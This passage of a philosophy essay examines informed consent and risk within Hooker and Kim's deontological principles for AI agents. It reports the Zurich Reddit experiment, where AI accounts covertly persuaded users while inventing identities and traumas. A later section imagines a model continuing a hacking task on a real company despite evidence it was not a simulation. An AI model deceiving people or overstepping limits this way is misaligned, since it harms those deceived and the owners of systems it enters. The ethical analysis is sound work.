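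A patient who will die without an operation has no realistic alternative either, and her consent is surely valid. Hooker and Kim can explain the difference by saying that the robber coerces me, whereas the surgeon didn't cause the illness. They do say that requiring options is meant to prevent coercion. But a person can lack options without anyone coercing them. Suppose the county's only nursing home admits only people who accept the reporting policy. Nobody has coerced the patient, but she has nowhere else to go.

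Making someone agree to an interference in order to receive a service is easier to defend when the service can't be provided without it. A surgeon cannot remove a tumour without cutting the patient. The nursing home could easily look after someone who hadn't agreed to the reports, so making her agree to them to get a bed is harder to defend.

Medical ethics usually sets four conditions for informed consent: disclosure of the relevant information, understanding, voluntariness and competence. The US Army's course text *Health Care Ethics II* defines informed consent as the free authorisation of a procedure by a competent person who has sufficient information. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) base their account on a theory of autonomous action, in which a person must act intentionally, with understanding and free of other people's control. Understanding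 and freedom from control come in degrees, so Faden and Beauchamp require substantial rather than perfect autonomy.

Hooker and Kim don't list competence as a separate condition, and coherence is a poor substitute for it. A six-year-old can have a coherent plan to let the doctor mend a broken leg, but a hospital would still ask a parent. Burton and colleagues describe a harder case, that of Joe, who has early dementia and a defibrillator. His cardiologist tells him that restarting his heart would be very painful and would probably have to happen repeatedly. Joe asks to have the device turned off at his next visit, then changes his mind at home. Neither his doctor nor his wife is sure that he understood. Both of his decisions might be coherent, so the doctor can't use coherence to decide which to follow.

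People who expect to lose competence can write an advance directive, which records their wishes or names someone to decide for them. The admission form works similarly if the patient signs it while she is lucid and the home applies it when missing a dose has left her disoriented. This similarity is a good reason to let her earlier consent limit her later plans.

The conditions also depend on what consent is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists seven main arguments for requiring it: protection, autonomy, preventing abuse, trust, self-ownership, non-domination and personal integrity. It also points out that the argument from protection does not easily explain why a doctor should respect a refusal that is almost certainly bad for the patient. Hooker and Kim, who rely on autonomy, can explain this easily, because the patient's outing is her plan even if the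 streets are dangerous.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that the standard medical account places too much weight on handing over information. Demands for more explicit and specific disclosure have no natural stopping point, because every procedure has countless consequences and true descriptions. Consent also does not carry over from one description to another. Agreeing to a blood test is not agreeing to a test that will reveal whether my father is my biological father, even if it is the same test.

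Similarly, a patient who agrees that the robot may tell the nurses about her tablets hasn't thereby agreed to be kept indoors. Hooker and Kim deal with this by requiring her to understand the consequences, but they don't say which ones. Under their theory, these should be the consequences that would block her plans, but the staff may not know what her plans are. Manson and O'Neill offer a more usable limit. They regard consent as a communication in which one person sets aside particular obligations that another owes them. The staff would then have to explain what they normally owe the patient, such as not confining her, and which of those obligations she would be setting aside.

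### Consent as the waiver of a right

Manson and O'Neill hold a version of the usual view, that consent waives a right. I have a right not to be cut, and by consenting I release the surgeon from the duty not to cut me. Prabhumoye and colleagues likewise describe informed consent as permitting something that would normally infringe a person's right to govern themselves. On this view, I can consent without changing my plans.

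The two accounts give different results when the person has no plan at stake. Suppose a surgeon lets students practise an intimate examination on a patient who is under anaesthetic for something else. The examination does her no harm, she never finds out, and she had no plans for that half-hour. On the waiver account, the students needed her permission because it is her body. On Hooker and Kim's account, they interfered with no plan, so there was nothing for her to consent to, which is very hard to accept.

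Hooker and Kim's account may also require consent where the waiver account doesn't. If I book the last table at a restaurant where you were planning to eat, I block your plan without touching anything that is yours. On their account I may need your consent, unless you planned to eat there only if a table was free.

People also adapt their plans to interference they haven't consented to. Suppose my neighbour's robot mower blocks our shared path every Saturday morning. My neighbour ignores my complaints, so I now plan to use the path on Saturdays only if the mower isn't there. My plan contains the condition that consent would have added, so the mower no longer conflicts with it, even though I never consented to the interference.

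Hooker and Kim could reply that their principle requires me to have *given* informed consent, and I gave none. This is true, but it undermines their explanation. If the changed plan makes the interference permissible, it should do so however the change came about. If giving consent is essential, then consent must do more than change the plan, as it does on the waiver account.

The two accounts agree more often than this suggests, partly because the non-interference test depends on what an agent must believe. Suppose I say that you may borrow my car on Saturday, then decide to use it myself without telling you. Your taking the car would block my new plan. But you have no reason to think it would, so you are not rationally constrained to believe that you are interfering. You may take the car until I tell you otherwise, just as you could if I had waived a right and not yet reclaimed it.

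### Agreeing to one's own enslavement

McDonald objects that people can plan to treat themselves wrongly, and asks whether someone's plan to be sold into slavery makes it right. Kim and colleagues count enslavement as an extreme violation of autonomy because it interferes with so many ethical plans. But if the slave has consented, each of those plans becomes conditional, as in "I will visit my sister on Sunday if my owner allows it", and the owner does not interfere with the plan by refusing.

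McDonald was discussing the 2018 and 2021 papers, which don't include the requirement that consent be a coherent plan. Adding that requirement doesn't rule out every case of people selling themselves into slavery. Suppose a man sells himself for £200,000 because his daughter needs an operation and he can't pay for it any other way. If every parent in his position did the same, the price of slaves might fall, but he could rationally believe that buyers would still pay enough. His reasons for selling himself would still hold, so his plan passes the generalisation test.

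Hooker and Kim might find a different incoherence in a man's agreement to obey every future order. They object to interference because it amounts to deciding not to do what one decides to do, and he seems to be doing that. But the conditions in his plans remove the contradiction, as they did for the traveller. A soldier also agrees to obey orders, though for a few years and within limits, and few people think enlisting is incoherent.

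Requiring that people have realistic alternatives rules out more sales. The father had no other way to save his daughter, and most people who would sell themselves are probably desperate too. But the requirement doesn't rule out a sale by someone rich and eccentric who wants an owner.

Suppose a year later the father decides to leave, and his owner locks the gate. If consent works by changing the plans he actually has, it ended when he changed his mind, and the owner is interfering with an ethical plan. He could agree to serve, but nobody could force him to continue. If consent instead limits the plans he can rationally have, his plan to leave is irrational and the owner may lock the gate.

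If Hooker and Kim let consent lapse when a person's plans change, they get the right answer about the slave, but they also free the nursing-home patient from the reporting policy as soon as she decides to go out. They could instead let consent bind a person on a limited matter, provided that the person can still end the whole arrangement. Consent would then bind the patient, who can give notice and move out, but not the slave, who can never leave. Hooker and Kim's formulas don't include this condition.

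McDonald would appeal to Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating oneself as a mere means. By that principle, selling oneself into slavery is wrong even if the slave never wants to leave. Under the limit on binding consent, only preventing the slave from leaving would be wrong.

### Actual, implied and hypothetical consent

Consent is actual when a person says yes or signs a form. It can justify serious interference, even interference that is bad for the person, such as removing a kidney to give to a stranger. It covers only what the person agreed to.

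Implied consent is less definite. *Health Care Ethics II* uses the term for approval inferred from a patient's conduct, for voluntary submission to a procedure by someone who apparently knows what it involves, and for presumed consent in a life-threatening emergency. Someone who rolls up a sleeve for a nurse with a syringe has agreed to an injection without saying so. Prabhumoye and colleagues think implied consent is enough for routine treatment, because people wouldn't go to the doctor if they didn't want to be treated. Risky or experimental procedures need explicit consent.

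They add that implied consent can fail when nobody has explicitly informed the person and when reasonable expectations don't match reality. A patient who rolls up a sleeve for a flu vaccine has not agreed to test a new one.

Hooker's 2018 draft uses "implied consent" in an unusual sense. An agent consents to interference if rationality requires us to attribute to that agent an intention to interfere with the same plan in the same circumstances, and if consenting would be a coherent plan. In this sense, the burglar consents to being tied up without giving any sign of agreement.

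Hooker says this doesn't permit us to do to others whatever they would do to us, since the other principles still apply. Oddly, though, a burglar who would never tie anyone up has not consented to being tied up, so the householder has less freedom to restrain him than to restrain a burglar who would.

In the draft, Hooker also infers consent from duty. Powering down a household robot for repair stops it from doing its work, which would normally violate its autonomy. But Hooker suggests that the robot may be obliged to undergo the repair, since otherwise it could not carry out its duties, and concludes that a fully autonomous robot would consent. Applying this inference to people would be dangerous. A father may have a duty to stay healthy for his children, but a surgeon can't treat that duty as consent to an operation the father has refused.

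Hypothetical consent is what a person would have agreed to if someone had asked. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. I might have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, before I learned it was valuable, but that doesn't entitle you to buy it for $100 now. My hypothetical consent may still be evidence of what I want.

Hooker and Kim can usually justify treating an unconscious patient without appealing to hypothetical consent, as doctors often do. A woman knocked unconscious in a fall from her bicycle has plans for the coming week that death would block, and emergency treatment interferes with none of them. If she carries a card refusing blood transfusions, she also has a plan that a transfusion would block. The doctors can't override that plan by arguing that a sensible person would have agreed to the transfusion.

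### People a machine cannot ask

Joint autonomy seems to require consent from everyone driverless cars put at risk, including anyone who walks along a road, but pedestrians haven't signed any agreement with the cars' makers.

Under Hooker and Kim's conditions, going outside can't count as valid consent even to ordinary traffic, because staying indoors for life is not a realistic alternative to walking near cars. It might count under a less strict test that only requires avoiding Prabhumoye and colleagues' two problems. Neither problem arises with ordinary traffic, because people know that cars are dangerous and roughly how drivers behave. Both can arise with a car testing new software, if pedestrians don't know it is there or if it brakes later than a human driver would.

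Hooker's implied consent would cover other drivers, who impose the same kind of risk on me as I do on them, but not a child or an adult who has never driven. A government can license the cars, and voters can influence the terms, but someone who voted against the licence hasn't consented either. If driverless cars are justified, it must be for some reason other than the consent of the people they might hit.

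Millar's "tunnel problem" shows how easy it is to forget these people. Sarah's driverless car is approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips in the road. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Sarah. In a 2014 poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, 77 per cent of participants said engineers did not have the moral authority to decide what the car should do. They were almost evenly split over whether the user or policymakers should decide. Sarah could consent to a setting that sacrifices her, but she can't consent on behalf of the child.

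McDonald argues that consent would not be enough even if every pedestrian had given it. In his view, if people agree when buying their own cars that such cars may swerve into pedestrians, their agreement does not make it right to kill them when they are on foot.

It is easier to ask for consent from people who receive an agent's messages, since a message can include a question. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) assesses Dora, a system that phones patients. It acknowledges that patients have only a limited capacity to give informed consent to Dora, but treats consent as implicit when they accept and continue the call. This is reasonable if Dora begins by explaining that it is a machine and why it is calling. If a patient thinks Dora is a nurse, staying on the line shows only a willingness to talk to a nurse. Individual clinicians generally can't give informed consent, because the healthcare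 provider decides whether to use the system.

A user may also agree to let an agent speak for them. Prabhumoye and colleagues compare this to hiring an interpreter, who temporarily represents someone who doesn't speak the language. But the user's agreement covers only the user. If 400 people asked their agents to phone the same small restaurant on Friday evening to look for a table, the calls would keep the staff from serving dinner, even though every user had consented.

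### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView to test whether AI could change people's views. People on this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to Ho (2025), and the researchers told none of them that a machine was writing the comments.

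Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the comments, which Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. The archive contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts, in 1,515 threads. The experimenters' system generated 16 possible replies to each post, and a language model chose the one to publish. For some replies, other models first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

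Jaidka and Ahmed found that in 67.2 per cent of the comments, the AI referred to the other person's identity or claimed one itself. In 42.9 per cent, it claimed an identity or experience of its own. It claimed professional authority in some comments and described personal trauma in others.

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that a Reddit representative called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The researchers decided not to publish their results. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics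 concerns* (2025).

An ethics committee at the university reviewed the project in April 2024. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding.

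The experiment blocked the plans of r/ChangeMyView users who intended to discuss their views with people, because AI accounts took a person's place in the conversation. The persuasion itself was not interference, since people post there to have others try to change their minds, and those who only wanted good arguments may have received some. The researchers didn't know which users planned to talk with people, but with more than 1,500 threads, they could not rationally deny that there were some. The experiment therefore violated joint autonomy unless the users had consented.

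Posting on the forum implies consent to being contradicted by strangers, but not to being profiled by a machine that pretends to have suffered a trauma. Nobody had informed the users, and what happened wasn't what they reasonably expected, so implied consent fails for both of the reasons Prabhumoye and colleagues give.

Ho reports that the researchers defended their approach by saying it was impractical to ask for consent beforehand. This argument has some merit, because people who know that they may be arguing with a machine may respond differently. But neither the difficulty of getting consent nor a low risk is a substitute for consent. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says that taking part in a study is a service to others, and that researchers must tell participants about even small risks.

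Other researchers have studied AI persuasion with consent. All participants in the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave informed consent, and none were told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They could agree to join a conversation study without knowing which partner they would get. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the researchers told participants in advance that the information might be inaccurate and didn't hide that their partner was an AI. They corrected the false claims before anyone left.

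These experiments show that consent doesn't require researchers to reveal everything. But because they studied volunteers under conditions the researchers set, they can't show exactly how people behave on an open forum. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators to invite volunteers who would accept an unannounced AI reply during the following months. The group would have been smaller and less typical, but its members would have consented.

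### Approving requests unread

AI agents that can run programs, send emails or spend money often ask the user for permission first. Clicking "Allow" satisfies Hooker and Kim's condition about understanding only if the user knows what the request is for, even though the click looks like actual consent.

Suppose a programming agent makes 80 requests for permission in a working day, and each takes 30 seconds to read and understand. Reading them all would take the user 40 minutes. If the first 79 are harmless, the user will probably approve the eightieth without reading it, even if it would delete a week's work. The designer may be unable to tell whether a particular user read a particular request. But a designer who has a million users, and can see in the logs that most clicks come within half a second, can't rationally believe that everybody is reading the requests.

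An agent might get better consent by asking less often. Millar points out that a hospital patient who has consented to a course of treatment doesn't have to approve every drug. The nurse can choose among drugs within the accepted standard of care, and must consult the patient again only if the course of treatment changes. An agent could ask once for permission to reorganise a folder, then ask again only before doing something of a different kind, such as deleting files permanently or writing to a client. The comparison is imperfect, because nurses work to a professional standard that patients can rely on, while an agent's users may not know what it will do without asking again.

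Patients can also talk to a doctor, who can notice that they look confused and explain again. Burton and colleagues note that there is rarely a human mediator between a user and a device. They also worry about convenience. Gmail's suggested replies are optional, but their convenience encourages people not to write their own. An "Allow always" button similarly encourages people not to read permission requests.

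Permission requests also blur the difference between consent and authorisation. When I allow an agent to delete my draft, I consent to interference with my own plans. But if the agent asks to delete a folder I share with three colleagues, I can authorise it to act for me but can't consent for them. Even if I read every word of the request, the agent would still need their agreement before interfering with their plans for the folder.

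## What the agent must believe, and how the tests handle risk

An agent that is about to delete a shared folder may not know whether anyone still needs it. All three principles deal with such gaps in knowledge by judging the agent on what it can rationally believe, but the beliefs concern different things:

- Generalisation depends on how others would react. The watch thief would have to believe that shops would go on leaving watches unguarded even if everyone stole them.
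- Non-interference depends on other people's plans: what they mean to do, on what conditions, and whether the action would stop them.
- Informed consent depends on what someone has understood and accepted, and on whether they had a realistic alternative.

In the generalisation and non-interference tests, doubt favours the agent, so an agent that knows nothing about its neighbours' plans is free to act.

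The published formulas contain no such rule for consent. Hooker and Kim's rule for the medicine robot includes the patient's consent as a fact among its conditions, with no symbol for belief. The rule can pass every test even if the robot applies it to the wrong patient because the office misfiled a form. Hooker and Kim do say that the staff "must satisfy themselves" that the patient understands what will follow if she refuses her medicine. That puts the burden of proof on the staff, so if nobody can tell whether she agreed, the robot may not report her. This is the better default, since otherwise a lost form would count as consent.

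### Why rational belief and not truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* opens with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which. She should surely prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would do him more good.

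If the right choice depended on the facts rather than on what Jill believes, she should prescribe whichever drug cures John, but she can't use that advice because she doesn't know which drug it is. Tarsney (2018) rejects such a standard for the same reason in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*.

Hooker and Kim have a further reason to prefer rational belief. Their principles test whether an agent's reasons are coherent, and a fact that the agent could not have known doesn't make its reasoning incoherent. In their 2019 preprint, Kim and colleagues similarly don't want to call a choice wrong under the utilitarian principle simply because a rational belief about its consequences turned out to be false.

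The standard excuses honest mistakes. A nurse who injects a drug from a sealed and labelled vial has acted ethically even if the factory filled the vial with the wrong substance. The hospital may still owe the patient compensation.

People can also fail the non-interference test without doing any harm. If I lock a cellar door just after hearing someone go down the stairs, I fail the test even if that person has already left by another door.

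### The braking example

Kim and colleagues apply the non-interference test to a driver who has to decide in an instant. A pedestrian, *b*, runs out in front of *a*'s car. Another driver, *c*, is following closely and may hit *a*'s car if *a* stops suddenly. Write:

- D: *b* is dashing in front of *a*'s car.
- F: *c* is following *a*'s car closely.
- S: *a* slams on the brake.

The driver *a*, or the software designer if the car drives itself, must choose between two plans:

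D ∧ F ⇒ S

D ∧ F ⇒ ¬S

Both *b* and *c* have plans that an injury would block. Say that *b* is going to lunch, with reasons C(b) and action L, and *c* is going to work, with reasons C(c) and action W. Braking is consistent with *c*'s plan if

◇P(S ∧ W) ∨ ¬□P(D ∧ F ∧ C(c))

The left-hand side is true because the driver can rationally believe that it is possible to brake without a collision, in which case *c* still gets to work. Kim and colleagues add "even if this is improbable", where "this" refers to the safe outcome, so braking passes the test even when a crash is likely.

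Driving on is consistent with *b*'s plan if

◇P(¬S ∧ L) ∨ ¬□P(D ∧ F ∧ C(b))

The left-hand side is false in this case. The 2019 preprint describes driving on as "certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian", so *a* cannot rationally believe that *b* will still get to lunch. The right-hand side is also false, because wanting lunch doesn't prevent anyone from running into a road. Driving on violates *b*'s autonomy, so *a* should brake. Kim and colleagues see no need to apply the other principles, since only one plan is left. They add in the preprint that there is little point in polling drivers about such a case, because physics determines the answer.

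This is the right answer, but it depends on the word "certain". If braking had a 95 per cent chance of causing a crash, it would pass because of the 5 per cent chance that it would not. If *b* were quick and had a 5 per cent chance of leaping clear when *a* drove on, driving on would pass for the same reason, although it would probably kill *b*.

When both options pass, the utilitarian principle decides between them, and it does take account of probabilities. If the crash would only dent two cars, *a* should still brake. But the non-interference principle no longer protects *b*, so a small change in probability can reverse the verdict. Suppose *c*'s car is a minibus, and braking has a 30 per cent chance of killing all eight people in it. Braking then means 2.4 expected deaths, compared with one at most if *a* drives on. If *b*'s death is certain, driving on violates *b*'s autonomy and *a*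 must brake. If *b* has a 1 per cent chance of leaping clear, both options pass, and *a* must drive on because 0.99 expected deaths is better than 2.4.

The problem comes largely from the P in the 2021 formula, which requires only a rational belief that the safe outcome is *possible*. The 2018 version has no P at this point. It counts braking as a violation if *a* would be irrational to deny that braking will block *c*'s plan, and when the chance of a crash is 95 per cent, denying it may well be irrational. The 2018 version therefore allows likely harms to count, but somebody has to say how likely a harm must be. The 2021 version avoids that question, but it might permit even throwing a bomb into a crowd, since bombs sometimes fail to go off.

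### Forbidding every risk, or only certain harm

Other theories with strict prohibitions have the same difficulty. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) traces the difficulty to Robert Nozick, who discussed it in 1974 in connection with natural rights. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) turned it into an objection to absolutism, the view that some kinds of action are wrong whatever the alternatives.

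Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three options an absolutist has for an action that might be of a forbidden kind. The absolutist can forbid the action if there is any chance that it is of that kind, only if this is certain, or only if the chance exceeds some threshold.

The 2021 formula comes close to forbidding only violations that are certain to happen. Huemer objects that such a prohibition is pointless, because almost nothing is certain. For example, the driver might not hit the pedestrian.

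Forbidding every risk is no better. As Huemer points out, almost anything I do might break a promise I've forgotten making. D'Alessandro applies the point to machines in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, arguing that virtually every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that had to avoid every such chance couldn't act at all. The driver can't avoid risk by doing nothing, either, because that means driving on.

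An absolutist might say that when every option is risky, the agent should take the least risky one. But a common way of building a prohibition into a calculation is to treat a violation as infinitely bad, which makes it impossible to compare risks. In *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), Martin Smith gives the example of a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three medicines, whose chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in a hundred million. The doctor should obviously choose the safest. But an infinite harm multiplied by any of these probabilities is still infinite, so the calculation treats all three medicines as equally bad.

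### Thresholds

A threshold seems more sensible. If it is 10 per cent, for example, an agent must not take any action that has more than a 10 per cent chance of blocking someone's ethical plan, however much good the action would do, but it may weigh smaller risks against benefits.

One objection is that any such number is arbitrary. Tarsney asks why there should be nothing wrong with a 27 per cent chance of breaking a promise if a 28 per cent chance is strictly forbidden.

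Small risks also add up. In Jackson and Smith's example, as Tarsney retells it, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You may kill a skier who is doing this on purpose, but not one who is unaware of the danger, and you don't know which kind each skier is. Hooker and Kim's principle has a similar structure, since it protects only people whose plans are ethical.

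If each skier independently has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent, the threshold allows you to shoot either. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17 per cent, so you may not shoot both. Shooting one skier has no effect on the other, so it is odd that two permissible actions should be forbidden together.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, argue that the paradox disappears if the prohibition rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. With a threshold of 10 per cent, neither skier is entitled to object to a 9 per cent chance of being killed while innocent. Neither skier faces the combined 17 per cent chance, so nobody is entitled to object to it, and you may shoot both.

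Huemer gives a counterexample to views of this kind. Joe, a soldier in a just war, can end it by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Either act would save many more people than it killed. With a threshold of 10 per cent for each individual, Joe is not allowed to shoot the brother but is allowed to destroy the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10 per cent chance of dying.

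Hooker and Kim can avoid this result by appealing to joint autonomy, because Joe cannot rationally deny that the missile will block the plans of somebody in the ten cities. But joint autonomy makes small risks add up again. Huemer imagines courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of the threshold. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the chance must be less than one in 10,000, but a million convictions could still include nearly 100 innocent people. The government could not rationally deny that some of those convicted were innocent, so joint autonomy would forbid the courts, just as it seemed to forbid selling cars.

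One could instead limit the total risk that an agent takes over a series of actions. A delivery robot with an allowance of 10 per cent could take ten risks of 1 per cent and would then have to stop. Huemer objects that the proof jurors need to convict a defendant would then depend on how many other people they had already convicted.

Tarsney uses a principle called stochastic dominance to try to show that the threshold need not be arbitrary. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. In his example, I have tickets for a game this afternoon but may have promised to help my friend Petunia paint her house. Keeping a promise ranks above any amount of fun, and breaking one ranks below any amount of boredom. If the chance that I promised is 50 per cent or more, painting dominates going to the game. If the chance is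 lower, painting does not dominate, because the game is then more likely to give me a result at least as good as an enjoyable afternoon with no promise broken.

So in simple cases the threshold is 50 per cent, and nobody has to choose it. This threshold is very lenient, though. Tarsney agrees that a judge shouldn't disregard a 49 per cent chance that the defendant is innocent, and he allows for other principles that demand more caution.

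He also treats shooting the two skiers as two separate choices, even if you hit both with one bullet. This implies, very counterintuitively in his view, that you may not take a shot that would hit both skiers if it is the only shot possible, but you may take it if you could also have shot them one at a time.

Even a well-chosen threshold may give no guidance when every option exceeds it. If a car must either brake or drive on, and each has a 95 per cent chance of blocking someone's plan, a threshold of 50 per cent forbids both. D'Alessandro points out that the threshold then provides no basis for preferring the less harmful act.

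### Weighing risks and ignoring tiny ones

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) discuss the view that saving a life always matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. They argue that absolutists, who hold views like this, can answer their critics by using orthodox expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability.

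Expected utility theory can accommodate this view if the total badness of headaches has a limit. Suppose a death counts as −100, and the total for headaches approaches −1 without reaching it. No number of headaches is then as bad as a certain death. But a 0.5 per cent chance of a death counts as only −0.5, so an agent may take that chance to prevent headaches that count as −0.8. The drawback is that once there are enough headaches, another million make the total almost no worse.

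Huemer prefers to give every prohibition a finite weight and multiply it by the chance of a violation. A large enough benefit could then justify even a certain violation. Both methods handle the original braking case well, because a 95 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian is far worse than a 95 per cent chance of denting a car.

Hooker and Kim would have to change their argument to adopt either method. They object to interference because they think it involves a contradiction, and contradictions don't have degrees. Kim and colleagues call murder and enslavement extreme violations because these acts interfere with so many plans, which suggests that an agent could minimise the expected number of plans it blocks. But people don't have a definite number of plans, and blocking a hundred trips to the shops is not as bad as blocking one person's only chance to have children.

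A more modest change would allow agents to ignore very small risks, as most of us already do. Martin Smith notes that many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, even though they know the drive might kill someone.

Deciding which risks are small enough to ignore is difficult because the answer can depend on whether the risks are considered separately or together. Suppose a delivery robot passes 100 people on its round and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of knocking down each of them. Its chance of knocking down at least one person is about 1 in 1,000. If it may ignore risks below 1 in 10,000, it may ignore the risk to each person but not the combined risk. Barrington (2022) discusses this kind of problem as partition sensitivity in *Deontological decision theory*.

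Smith's solution is to judge which risks are negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, rather than how improbable it is. Hooker and Kim could adapt this to rational belief by saying that it is irrational to count on an abnormal outcome. Driving on would then violate *b*'s autonomy, because it would be abnormal for *b* to leap clear of a speeding car at the last moment. Braking would pass the test if *c* could normally stop in time, but not if *c* were so close that only extraordinary luck could prevent a crash. This matches how people talk about what a driver should have expected. It would be harder to apply to a machine that is new to the streets, because nobody yet knows what is normal for it.

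### Who decides what is rational to believe

Hooker and Kim hold that their method needs human judgement only in matters of fact, but they leave the programmer to decide how much evidence would make it irrational to deny that drivers would ignore a siren. Whether drivers would do so is a matter of fact, but two engineers could agree on all the data and still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

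The programmer may also have a stake in what they believe. Suppose a scooter company faintly suspects that its brakes fail in the rain. It can go on believing that they work unless it tests them and finds a fault, after which it can no longer rationally deny that its scooters will injure people. The company can therefore pass the ethical tests more easily by finding out less. According to Lee-Stronach, Holly Smith argued in 2014 that deontologists cannot consistently require people to gather more information before acting.

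Hooker and Kim could reply that skipping the test is itself an action, so it must satisfy the generalisation principle. The company skips the test because it would rather not know the result and because customers will buy the scooters anyway. If every manufacturer with these reasons skipped its safety tests, customers would lose confidence or the government would make the tests compulsory, so the plan fails the principle. But this argument applies only to a company that deliberately avoids the evidence, not to one that never thought about rain.

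An agent can also pass different tests by relying on beliefs that contradict each other. Suppose a firm's robots leave crates on the pavement for an hour, and the firm has no idea whether the street is busy. The firm passes the generalisation test by assuming that the street is quiet, in which case the council would tolerate the crates even if every firm left them there. It passes the non-interference test by assuming that the street is busy, in which case a passer-by would always move a crate for someone in a wheelchair. Either belief is rational when the firm knows so little, but they can't both be true.

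The published formulas allow this because each has its own ◇. If G and N are the factual claims the plan relies on to pass the two tests, the firm satisfies ◇G ∧ ◇N. A stricter rule would require ◇(G ∧ N), so the agent would have to pass both tests on a single set of beliefs.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Suppose an AI developer tests whether a model can break into computer systems. The developer tells the model that it is in a simulation, but someone has connected it to the internet by mistake, and it breaks into the network of a real business. While breaking in, it finds evidence that the business is real, such as new emails arriving from customers, but it carries on.

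If the model lacked enough evidence that the systems were real, the standard of rational belief would excuse it, as it excuses the nurse with the mislabelled vial. The model could rationally believe that the company was simulated and so had no staff whose plans an intruder could block. Any blame would belong to the people who set up the test, if they could have checked the connection. But an agent that has enough evidence can no longer rationally rely on what its instructions say.

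The 2021 formula makes it hard to say how much evidence is enough. An agent could always suppose that a sufficiently good simulation would produce the same evidence, so it might never have to conclude that it was interfering with anyone.

A designer could reverse the default, so that a model must treat a system as real unless it has good evidence that it isn't. Stopping unnecessarily in a simulation wastes some of the testers' time, but carrying on in the real world means breaking into somebody's network. The model should also be especially careful about concluding that it is in a simulation, because that conclusion allows it to carry on with its task.

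### Inferring what other people plan to do

Even an agent that weighs evidence fairly has to work out people's plans from what they say and do. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues compared language models with people on tests of this ability. GPT-4 matched and sometimes outperformed people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Further tests suggested that it could tell which explanation was more likely but tended not to commit to it.

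That kind of caution could make a model less restrained under the non-interference test, which forbids an action only if the agent must believe that it would interfere. If the medicine robot never concludes that the patient is going out, the test still allows it to report her.

*SimpleToM* (Gu et al., 2024) found that models could identify what a person believed and still fail to predict what that person would do. In one story, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, but the crisps inside are mouldy. Models were good at inferring that Mary didn't know about the mould. They were much worse at predicting that she would pay for the crisps, and worse again at judging whether paying was reasonable. The non-interference test relies on predictions of this kind.

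These results are a poor guide to how often today's models make such mistakes, because today's models are far more capable than those of 2024. But the 2026 study of stories about a hospital doctor still found that models and people attributed different motives to the same behaviour.

A machine dealing with one person can often ask about her plans. If the robot asks the patient whether she is going out today, her answer will usually be better evidence than her coat and shoes. A designer who writes a rule for 10,000 future patients can't ask them, so must estimate how many will have plans that the rule would block.

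## Conflicts between the tests and cases they leave undecided

Even after a designer has worked out what people are planning, the tests may give conflicting results for an action. The table gives five examples. The last column applies the utility principle, which compares the benefits of only those actions that pass the other tests.

| Case | Generalisation | Non-interference | Consent | Utility |
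|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guest tells a novelist that he loved her book, which he hasn't read, because it is convenient for her to believe it. | Fails | Passes | Not needed | Not considered |
| A nursing-home robot reports that a patient refused her tablet. She never agreed to this, and the staff will keep her indoors. | Passes | Fails | Missing | Not considered |
| A surgeon removes a harmless mole with the patient's consent, then bills her insurer for a suspected cancer because it never checks. | Fails | Passes | Given | Not considered |
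| A tall shopper ignores a stranger who can't reach a jar, because helping would be a nuisance. | Passes | Passes | Not needed | Fails |
| A surgeon lets students practise an intimate examination on an unconscious patient, because they need the practice and it won't harm her. | Passes | Passes | Not needed | Passes |

The tests only forbid actions. The novelist's pleasure can't make up for the guest's lie, nor can the patient's consent make up for the false bill. So the generalisation and non-interference tests never require an agent both to do something and not to do it. Problems arise when together they forbid everything the agent could do, or when they allow something that looks plainly wrong, like the students' examination.

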